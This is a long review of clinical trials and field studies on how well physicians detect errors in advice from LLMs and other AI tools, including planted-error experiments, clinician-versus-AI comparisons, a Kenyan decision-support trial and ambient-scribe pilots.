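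All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside the usual reference sources. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The trial's AEA RCT Registry entry, *Trust or Verify?*, specifies that cases with flawed and sound recommendations came in random order. A second registration, reproduced on MedPath as *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify.

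Reviewers scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the final diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points. The scoring plan gives half marks for a reasonable alternative, so these percentages are not exactly the share of correct diagnoses.

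Both gaps are averages over all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gaps on the cases with errors were twice as large, about 28 points overall and 37 on the final diagnosis. But a physician who spotted one error might have distrusted the correct advice too, in which case part of each gap would come from the cases without errors.

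The comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so some of the gap between the groups reflects the lack of correct advice rather than harm from the errors, as in the mammography experiment. But NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, notes that only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger than the averages show.

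This trial provides some of the best available evidence on Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which expects reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. The physicians had 20 hours of AI training, far more than most users of hospital software can expect, and errors in the advice still made their performance considerably worse. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. Ashoo therefore goes too far in concluding from the trial that AI training made no difference. Some researchers have turned from training to prompts at the moment of decision, as in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 trained physicians.

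Explanations are the other common remedy, and the FDA's exemption for decision support depends on clinicians being able to review the basis of a recommendation. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians an AI that made systematic errors. The clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Explanations from an LLM may also mislead. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students at the start of their training. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

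### Errors in text the AI has written

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the errors. A few other studies use mistakes that a model made on its own, which avoids the suspicion that researchers planted errors that were too easy or too hard to spot.

*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) tested GPT-4o on a Chinese examination for general practitioners. The model got 74 of 386 questions wrong and gave faulty explanations for 13 of its correct answers. The researchers then showed 137 trainees in general practice equal numbers of sound and faulty answers and asked them to mark each as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The typical trainee rejected 26% of the faulty answers and failed to accept 14% of the sound ones. The trainees' average sensitivity, d′, was 0.39. Someone who couldn't distinguish sound answers from faulty ones would score zero, and the example reviewer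 in the theory section scored about 1.4.

Under the accuracy condition, a reviewer who catches 26% of errors and wrongly overrides 14% of correct answers, as the trainees did, improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 35% of the time. GPT-4o was wrong on about 19% of the examination. In 1,000 such answers, the trainees would catch about 50 errors and reject about 113 correct answers. This calculation favors the trainees because it assumes they could correct every error they caught.

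The trainees were also less accurate on questions about clinical cases than on those about medical knowledge. GPT-4o did worst on the clinical cases too, with 57% correct, so the trainees were less accurate where its answers most needed checking, as one would expect if people and models find the same cases hard.

Ashoo cites a study with a worse result, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. Junior clinicians in simulated consultations detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. Without knowing how often they rejected accurate information, we can't tell whether they were poor at distinguishing it from hallucinations or just inclined to trust what they were given.

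*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no direct test among the studies it reviewed. A later trial, *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026), reports that well-structured abstracts of research that never took place readily persuaded acute-care doctors to act on them. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but showing that the polished writing was responsible would require a comparison with less polished fake abstracts.

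Results differ again when the reviewer knows the patient. In a trial at a children's emergency department, researchers randomly assigned families to discharge documents that staff assembled from templates or that an LLM drafted and a clinician reviewed. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports results for 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts. Clinicians removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the record, and caught 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. With so few errors the rates are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

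The two kinds of error call for different checks. A doctor who has just seen a child will probably notice a symptom the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation matches something in the record and reads like an ordinary medical phrase, so the clinician has to check what the letters meant in the original note. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, also found misread drug names or abbreviations in 14 of the 50 responses with fabricated or inaccurate content. The software had misread "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

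The assessors judged that none of the errors left in the children's final medical records was seriously consequential. So the clinicians may have been sensible to focus on invented statements rather than jargon. The trial was too small to settle this, because an error that harms one patient in several hundred would probably not have turned up.

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing, but most of the abbreviation errors survived. Hospitals that count edits as evidence of careful review could therefore be badly misled. The same is true of LLM-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in pilots clinicians nearly always had to edit such drafts, and that researchers commonly measured how much the text had changed. A doctor can change much of the wording and still send wrong advice. Schlicker and colleagues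 cite work on these drafts by Biro and colleagues (2025) as evidence against assuming that physicians reliably correct AI errors.

### Which errors clinicians catch, and which clinicians catch them

| Task | Reviewers | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying heart sounds, last block | 48 students, residents and doctors | Planted, in every recommendation | 58% (guessing gives 50%) |
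| Rating mammograms | 27 radiologists | Planted, in 12 of 40 suggestions | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |
| Judging examination answers | 137 trainees in general practice | The model's own, in half the answers | 26% |
| Reading medical information in simulated consultations | Junior clinicians | Hallucinations | 16% |
| Discharge documents, unsupported additions | Clinicians in a children's emergency department | The model's own, 22 in all | 82% |
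| Discharge documents, wrong abbreviations | The same clinicians | The model's own, 22 in all | 27% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the tasks by difficulty, because the reviewers had different numbers of answers to choose from and different goals. A listener who distrusts the AI's verdict on a heart sound has only one other answer to give, while a radiologist who rejects a BI-RADS rating must still pick the right one from several. The trainees judging examination answers knew that their job was to find mistakes, whereas a clinician signing a discharge document is mainly trying to send a child home.

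Despite these differences, reviewers consistently do best when they already know the fact that contradicts the AI, as the emergency clinicians did when the model invented something about a child they had examined. They do worse when they would have to look something up or work it out again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research consistent with this, in which people deferred more to an AI when its output was harder to verify.

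The catch rates in the table cover only things the AI wrote or recommended, not things it left out. The planted error closest to an omission is a heart murmur that the AI labelled normal. Schlicker and colleagues planted eight of these and 12 false alarms, but report a single accuracy figure for both. Omissions are common in AI-written notes. Asgari and colleagues, whose work is summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The experiments don't show whether omissions are harder to spot than other errors. They probably are, but a clinician who remembers the consultation well might notice what is missing.

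Experience only partly protects doctors against wrong advice. When the AI's suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as inexperienced ones did, but still got fewer than half right. In the glaucoma experiment, wrong advice swayed the experts less than the trainees. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that junior staff and non-specialists agree with incorrect advice more often. The heart-sound experiment found no effect of experience, but it included few experienced doctors.

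People who are worst at catching the AI's errors also tend to gain the most when it is right. In the glaucoma experiment, trainees improved by 14.2 points with AI and experts by 8.6, even though 30% of its judgements were wrong. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 185 second-year medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, mostly those who had started out weak, and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so they knew it had changed their minds but apparently couldn't tell whether their answers had improved.

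This makes it hard to choose a reviewer. Senior staff would catch more of the errors, but their time is scarce, and the software is often meant to save it.

### What planted errors cannot show

Experiments need many errors to measure how often people catch them, so they include far more than a usable product would make. The Lahore trial altered half of its cases, and the mammography experiment altered 30% after the opening run. In the African clinics, evaluators found fabricated or inaccurate content in 3.4% of 1,469 responses. The average losses in the experiments are therefore much too large to apply to practice. If a wrong recommendation lowers a physician's score by 28 points, as it may have done in the Lahore trial, an AI that is wrong 3.4% of the time lowers the average score by about one point per case. The catch rates are probably too high as well, since people watch less closely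 when errors are rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against generalising the mammography figures directly to practice.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than an AI's own, because researchers choose where to put them. An AI's own mistakes cluster in cases that are difficult for the AI, and often for the clinician too. An error planted in a straightforward case is therefore easier to catch, but a researcher could also invent an error more convincing than any the model would produce. Studies that used a model's own errors partly address this concern. Their catch rates range from 16% to 82%, so they give no sign that planted errors are systematically harder or easier to catch.

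Participants in a simulation may take less care than they would with a patient, because their mistakes harm no one, and they usually cannot examine the patient, ask a colleague or order another test. They also work without the interruptions, fatigue and time pressure of a hospital shift, which Schlicker and colleagues expect to make oversight harder. It is unclear which of these opposing influences is stronger. The emergency department trial, with real families waiting, produced both the highest catch rate in the table and one of the lowest.

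The models are also old. The Lahore trial, the examination study and the hallucination study all used GPT-4o, and the quality of newer systems varies. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* found clinical hallucinations in none of 24 responses from GPT-5.4 Thinking and in nine of 24 from DeepSeek-V3.2. The models' age is a smaller problem for judging human review than it may seem, because these experiments measure how clinicians respond to an error put in front of them, and a better model does not obviously change that. A better model does change how often clinicians encounter errors and what kind they encounter. If the remaining errors are subtle, the catch rate for GPT-4o's errors will overstate how well clinicians catch those of newer models.

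## Trials that compare the clinician, the AI and the two together

Studies that plant errors in the AI's answers show how clinicians respond to a wrong answer, but the researchers set the error rate. Comparison trials use the AI's actual answers and so keep its actual error rate. Clinicians work through a set of cases with and without the AI, and the AI works through the same cases alone. The three scores show whether clinicians and the AI together achieve synergy, which means scoring higher than either does alone.

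### The trial that started the debate

Much of the argument about whether doctors hold AI back began with a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). In late 2023, 50 US physicians, nearly half of them still in specialist training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4) as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, run three times on each case, had a median score of 92%.

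These scores measure the whole written answer, not the share of diagnoses that were correct. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders gave points for every part without knowing where the answer came from. The final diagnosis was worth at most two points, while the findings for and against the three candidates were worth up to 12. A physician who reached the right diagnosis but wrote little could therefore score lower than one who argued thoroughly for a wrong one. This scoring suits LLMs, which easily produce long answers.

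The 92% also does not show how well GPT-4 would do with patients. Clinicians had already interviewed and examined the patients in the cases and summarised the findings in text, so the model did not have to work out what to ask or which details mattered. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without physician oversight. The figure is also based on only 18 answers, and the model's 16-point lead over the unaided physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

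The trial is also weaker evidence about human review than it looks, because many of the physicians may never have seen an answer as good as the ones that scored 92%. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, while the physicians had no training in prompting and used the chatbot however they liked. Access to GPT-4 did little for the physicians' scores, but the trial does not show that they read good answers and rejected them.

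A later trial by the same group, on decisions about treatment and follow-up, had a different result. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 42%, about the same as physicians who used it (41%) and higher than physicians who didn't (34%).

### Stronger models, tested without a clinician

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave both sets of cases to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 (*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, *Science*, 2026). It scored 89% on the treatment cases, more than double the score of GPT-4 or the physicians who had used GPT-4. It scored 97% on the six diagnostic cases, but with so few cases, its estimated lead over the physicians with GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

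The treatment score may partly reflect how the answers were marked. allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that the 55-point gap between the model and the unaided physicians cannot be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such comparisons. Physicians ration low-yield tests and spread investigations over several visits, while an LLM faces no penalty for listing every test and referral in one answer. A marking scheme that counts recommendations can mark tests a doctor deliberately held back as omissions.

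Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The newer o1 model and two senior physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the information available at triage, after the emergency physician's assessment, and at admission. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from an AI. At triage, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. At admission, the figures were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians.

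This is stronger evidence than the written cases because nobody had tidied up the records. But Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a blinded second opinion, without making real-time decisions or managing patients. The physicians compared with o1 never met the patients either, so they lacked much of the information a doctor normally has.

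More importantly for review, no physician in the study worked with o1. The study shows that the AI has improved a great deal since Goh's trial, but it doesn't show whether doctors using o1 would come closer to its score than Goh's physicians came to GPT-4's.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO leaves the same question open. The system investigates a case step by step, choosing which tests to order, with one LLM playing five doctors with different jobs. In October 2026, it correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult published cases, against about 36% for physicians who could look things up, according to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Revell (2026) notes in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that these physicians were generalists. A generalist would normally refer many patients like these to a specialist.

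### Better than the clinician, worse than the AI

The best-known synthesis of trials that test people and AI together is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the meta-analysis's results in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

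The experiments predate today's models, but the pattern matters more as models improve. If it holds, combining clinicians and AI will stop improving performance and start reducing it on each task where AI overtakes clinicians.

Research on healthcare can look much more favourable, largely because it uses an easier standard. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, of which 121 (about 86%) reported positive findings. A finding counted as positive if it was better than human-only practice on the study's chosen outcome, which could be accuracy, speed or how well users liked the system. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 cannot show whether the clinicians improved on the AI's answers. Strong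 and colleagues warn against treating the 86% as an estimate of how well collaboration works.

The review *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* cites growing evidence that clinicians and AI together can outperform either alone. One of its examples is a study in which radiologists were faster and more sensitive with AI drafts than without them, but this does not show that they outperformed the AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises Liu and colleagues' analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

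Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, applied the stricter standard to two studies, one of chest X-rays and one of melanoma, a skin cancer. Both had recorded the clinician's answer with AI, the clinician's answer without it and the AI's own answer for the same cases. Each answer was a probability p that the patient had the condition, scored as 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the patient had it and 0 if not. A confident wrong answer therefore scores far lower than a hesitant one.

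Across 8,723 readings, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone in all six settings. For melanoma, AI advice raised the clinicians' average score by 0.084, most of what they would have gained by copying the AI, and left them 0.021 below it. In the four chest X-ray settings, they gained at most 0.019, and the remaining gap to the AI was always larger than the gain.

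### Why radiologists gained so little

A chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists suggests an explanation. Agarwal and colleagues found from this experiment that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight. Khosravi and Huo's X-ray data come from a dataset by Moehring, a co-author of that study, so the two results are probably not independent. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk about the experiment by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran it. The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at distinguishing patients with a condition from those without it, and its probability estimates were more accurate than those of 90%. Yet access to its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

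Rajpurkar's team calls this "automation neglect", the reverse of automation bias. The effect of AI advice also varied widely between cases. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar therefore proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about, and that clinicians read the rest and see the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

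The effect of AI help varied by clinician as well as by case. A follow-up study found substantial differences between clinicians, so giving the help to everyone creates what Rajpurkar calls "winners and losers". Experience may explain some of the variation. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), a study of case reports in endocrinology, the benefit depended on the physician's experience. A hospital could withhold the tool from radiologists who would lose accuracy with it, but to identify them it would have to test each one on many cases, because a small change in one person's score may be due to chance.

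### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Clinicians who are more suspicious of the AI reject more of its correct advice as well as more of its wrong advice, so a hospital needs to know whether rejecting correct advice or accepting wrong advice is its bigger problem.

To tell the failures apart, a study must record what the clinician first thought, what the AI advised and what the clinician finally decided in each case. Goh's trial cannot separate them because different physicians worked with and without GPT-4, and each physician who used it had a different conversation with it. Average scores in a meta-analysis cannot separate them either. Experiments with planted errors measure well how often people accept wrong advice, but they include so much wrong advice that they exaggerate how much of the damage comes from accepting it.

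Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded the answers of physicians alone, the AI alone and the two together. Forty-six physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw the answer of an LLM system called CORA and the passages it cited in support, which came from guidelines and a textbook. The researchers planted no errors in this material. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

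The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. By the usual standard this is a clear success, but the published counts imply that CORA's own answers were right in 87.5% of the same decisions. The counts also make it possible to work out where the physicians lost ground:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
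|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians' final answer was right in 31 of them, a catch rate of 34%. CORA was right in the other 644, and the physicians' final answer was wrong in 67 of those, a wrong-override rate of 10%. Overall, the physicians gave 36 fewer right answers with CORA than CORA gave alone. At these rates, review would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 24% of the time.

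In 219 of the disagreements, one side was right. CORA was right in 171 of these, and the physicians kept their wrong answer in 61 (36%). The physicians were right in the other 48, and they gave up their right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 (35%). The two errors occurred at nearly the same rate, but rejecting good advice led to more than three times as many wrong answers because CORA was right more often.

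Whether physicians thought the cited passages supported CORA's answer strongly predicted what they did. When they thought at least one passage supported it, they took CORA's good advice 77% of the time, against 34% when they saw no support. But when CORA was wrong and a passage seemed to support it, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, against 23 of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which passages looked convincing, so the passages may not have caused the difference. Still, the result is a warning about the FDA's criterion that clinicians should be able to review the basis of a recommendation, because a passage on the right disease can make a wrong answer look verified.

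Physicians may also reject some good advice because they cannot see the evidence behind it. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians were often sceptical of LLMs because they could not see how the model had gathered evidence for its conclusion. Such doubt is sensible, but in Chanda's study it was a poor reason to override CORA. CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where physicians saw no support for its answer. The physicians finished with 40 right answers in those cases, and would have had 50 if they had accepted all of CORA's answers.

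The study has limits that affect how widely its results apply. Every question had a single correct option, and no comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, a downloadable model that a hospital could run on its own computers. A version using the stronger GPT-5 answered 93.0% of the questions in a larger benchmark correctly. If physicians caught its errors and overrode its correct answers at the same rates as in the study, their review would reduce accuracy to about 86%.

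### Noise or missing context

These results support the view of Emanuel and colleagues that clinicians mostly add noise once the AI is better than they are. *RareLens* (2026) provides another example in rare diseases, where physicians improved substantially with help from a specialised LLM but were still less accurate than the model alone.

The dermatology physicians sided with CORA in 64% of disagreements when it was right and 35% when it was wrong, so they had some ability to spot its errors and "noise" does not quite describe their decisions. However, they relied on their own judgement more often than that ability justified. Selective review can also do little harm. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, nine primary care physicians filtered the AI's suggestions and made very few harmful changes to their own plans. One rejected its advice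 to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test. With only nine participants, the study is better evidence that this can happen than that it usually does.

The main objection to the "noise" reading is that the trials leave out much of what clinicians do. Flinders University's *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks* (2026) reports the view of researchers Ashley Hopkins and Erik Cornelisse that care depends on physical examination, listening to patients and understanding their circumstances, none of which appears in a text-based test. A doctor at the bedside may notice that a patient is more distressed than the notes suggest, or learn that they stopped taking a drug last week. Even when o1 did well on emergency records, it relied on information that nurses and doctors had gathered by questioning and observing patients and had chosen to write down.

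Khosravi and Huo's X-ray results are weak evidence of this. In both experimental designs, clinicians came closer to the AI's score when they had the patient's history, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

But the objection applies to both gathering information for the AI and reviewing its answer, which should be considered separately. A clinician who takes a history supplies information that the AI needs, which would be valuable even if nobody reviewed the AI's answer. The objection supports review only if the clinician knows something that the AI was never given. A radiologist who reads the same image as the software, with no more history than the software has, is in much the same position as the participants in these trials. A doctor who has just examined the patient is better placed to review the AI's answer, as were the clinicians in the trial of emergency discharge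 documents.

In a fairer test, clinicians would see patients, the AI would work from their notes, and researchers would score its answer before and after the clinicians changed it. The researchers would also need to record anything the clinicians knew that wasn't in the notes. Microsoft plans a different test with a US medical centre, in which patients will interact with its system directly. This could show how much of the history-taking an AI can do by itself.

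## Studies of AI in working clinics

Studies in working clinics have the real patients, workload and error rates that the experiments lack. Their main weakness is that the correct diagnosis may be unknown. Assessors usually have to judge a diagnosis afterwards from the medical record, and the clinician who may have missed an error also wrote that record. The studies miss any error that neither the clinician nor the assessors notice. Some errors become clear later, and trials of AI in mammography screening can count cancers that appear after a clear result, but a clinic that treats coughs and fevers rarely follows its patients for that long.

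### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and diagnoses and prescribes independently, often with no senior colleague to consult. In early 2024 Penda added AI Consult, a tool that runs on GPT-4o, to its electronic records. The clinical officer sees the patient and writes up the findings and a plan, which the tool comments on.

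Here the clinician answers first and the AI checks the answer, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. The clinician still makes the final decision. If a clinical officer ignores a good warning, the patient gets the care they would have had without the AI, whereas an AI's mistake reaches the patient when a radiologist overlooks it. The tool can still do harm if the clinician follows wrong advice, or if its approval reassures a clinician who has made a mistake.

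WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the sign "on any other day".

In the tool's first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. They found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the tool's responses and fabricated or inaccurate content in 3.4%. The potentially harmful advice most often recommended an unsuitable drug or left out an important possible diagnosis. The panel had safety concerns about a much larger share of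 the clinicians' own notes, 37% as they stood before the AI commented.

An AI that makes fewer dangerous mistakes than the person it checks could be very useful if that person responds to it. When the AI's advice was harmful, clinicians' final notes reflected at least part of it in 67 of 115 cases (58%). Clinicians used helpful advice to reduce a risk in their own notes in 118 cases, which the researchers put at 22% of the opportunities. They conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

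Inertia may explain part of that gap. The researchers later audited the 37 cases with the most serious concerns, and in most of them the AI had failed to object to something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. In such cases, a clinician who changes nothing appears to have followed harmful advice, whereas following helpful advice usually means changing something. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of consultations, so a gap would appear even if they trusted good and bad advice equally.

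Inertia is also a problem. In 362 consultations, clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan even though the AI had offered useful guidance. In a separate study, some of them said they lost confidence in the tool when it suggested, for instance, a drug they could not get. The safety study had no comparison group, and clinicians may have asked for advice mainly in harder cases, so it cannot show whether patients did better with the tool.

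### The randomised trial in Kenya

Penda then changed AI Consult to run in the background and respond at key points, such as when the clinician enters a diagnosis. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study in which Penda staff took part, calls this version a safety net. OpenAI and Penda published the results, and Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* gives the main figures. Across nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. OpenAI makes the underlying model and Penda runs the clinics, so both had an interest in a good result.

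Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Clinicians in the AI group saw a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. Some of the researchers work for Penda, but outside physicians judged the main outcome without knowing which group a patient's clinician was in.

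That outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

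The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, but a trial of this size could not rule out rare harms.

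The notes improved more clearly. When physicians graded 2,000 consultations, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But the software helped clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care did. The trial found no difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the LLM cost four cents.

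Clinicians' responses to red alerts help to explain why patients benefited so little. The panel examined 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions unjustified. It rated the advice as neutral or worse in only 82 cases, so most of the unjustified decisions must have followed advice that it considered safe.

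The panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly. Its members had read the AI's advice, which could have influenced their judgment, and they saw only the patient's record, while a clinical officer might have known that the patient could not afford a test or had already tried the drug. Even so, a tool that checks clinicians can prevent few errors if they seldom act fully on its most serious warnings.

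### AI-written notes and what edits reveal

Software that drafts notes from live consultations is also called an ambient scribe. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used one to produce 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts (4.7%), all from their own consultations and usually on the same day.

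Omissions appeared in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, the software misused something that was actually said, for example by recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The physicians judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed, and another left out a discussion of weight loss and fatigue.

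If the other drafts were similar, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error this serious. This estimate is rough because the physicians were volunteers and most assessed fewer drafts than the hospital had asked for. It could well be too low, since nobody compared the drafts with recordings of the consultations, and a physician who had forgotten a remark could not report it missing. But the survey defined an omission as anything the physician would have included, so some omissions may be matters of taste.

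The pilot also does not provide a catch rate. The physicians were looking for errors because a survey had asked them to, and Taylor and colleagues do not report whether the same errors remained in the signed notes. Technical problems limited their editing data to 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of these notes unchanged.

Physicians may leave a note unedited because they read it carefully and found it correct. This could be true of every unedited note, since physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed. Edits do not prove careful checking either, as the trial of emergency discharge documents showed.

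Heavy editing does not show that a draft was bad either. The ear, nose and throat specialists had no concerns about any of the 26 drafts they assessed, yet the median share of words changed was 34% among notes in their specialty with editing data. They may have preferred their own style. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed, and differences in the software's accuracy are unlikely to explain so wide a range.

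Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how much physicians edit notes over time, because a decline could be an early sign that they are becoming less vigilant. This makes more sense than judging individual notes, provided the hospital keeps monitoring the software after installing it. But physicians will also make fewer edits if the software improves. To tell whether the software has improved or physicians have become less vigilant, the hospital would still have to check a sample of signed notes against what was said.

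### Why a reviewer who was not there misses omissions

The physicians at Davis had been in the room, so they could notice when a draft left something out. Reviewers who know the patient only from the records are less able to do this. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, test a tool that summarises a patient's earlier notes. In comments on 147 summaries, the physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or errors five times.

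One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes being summarised. The physician noticed because the exercise was a test of the tool before the hospital introduced it. In ordinary use, a doctor reads the summary to avoid reading the notes, and could miss such an omission. Some of the gaps arose because the tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could take in only a few notes at a time. Newer models can take in far more text, but that may not prevent omissions like this one, because the model had already been given the note about the transplant assessment.

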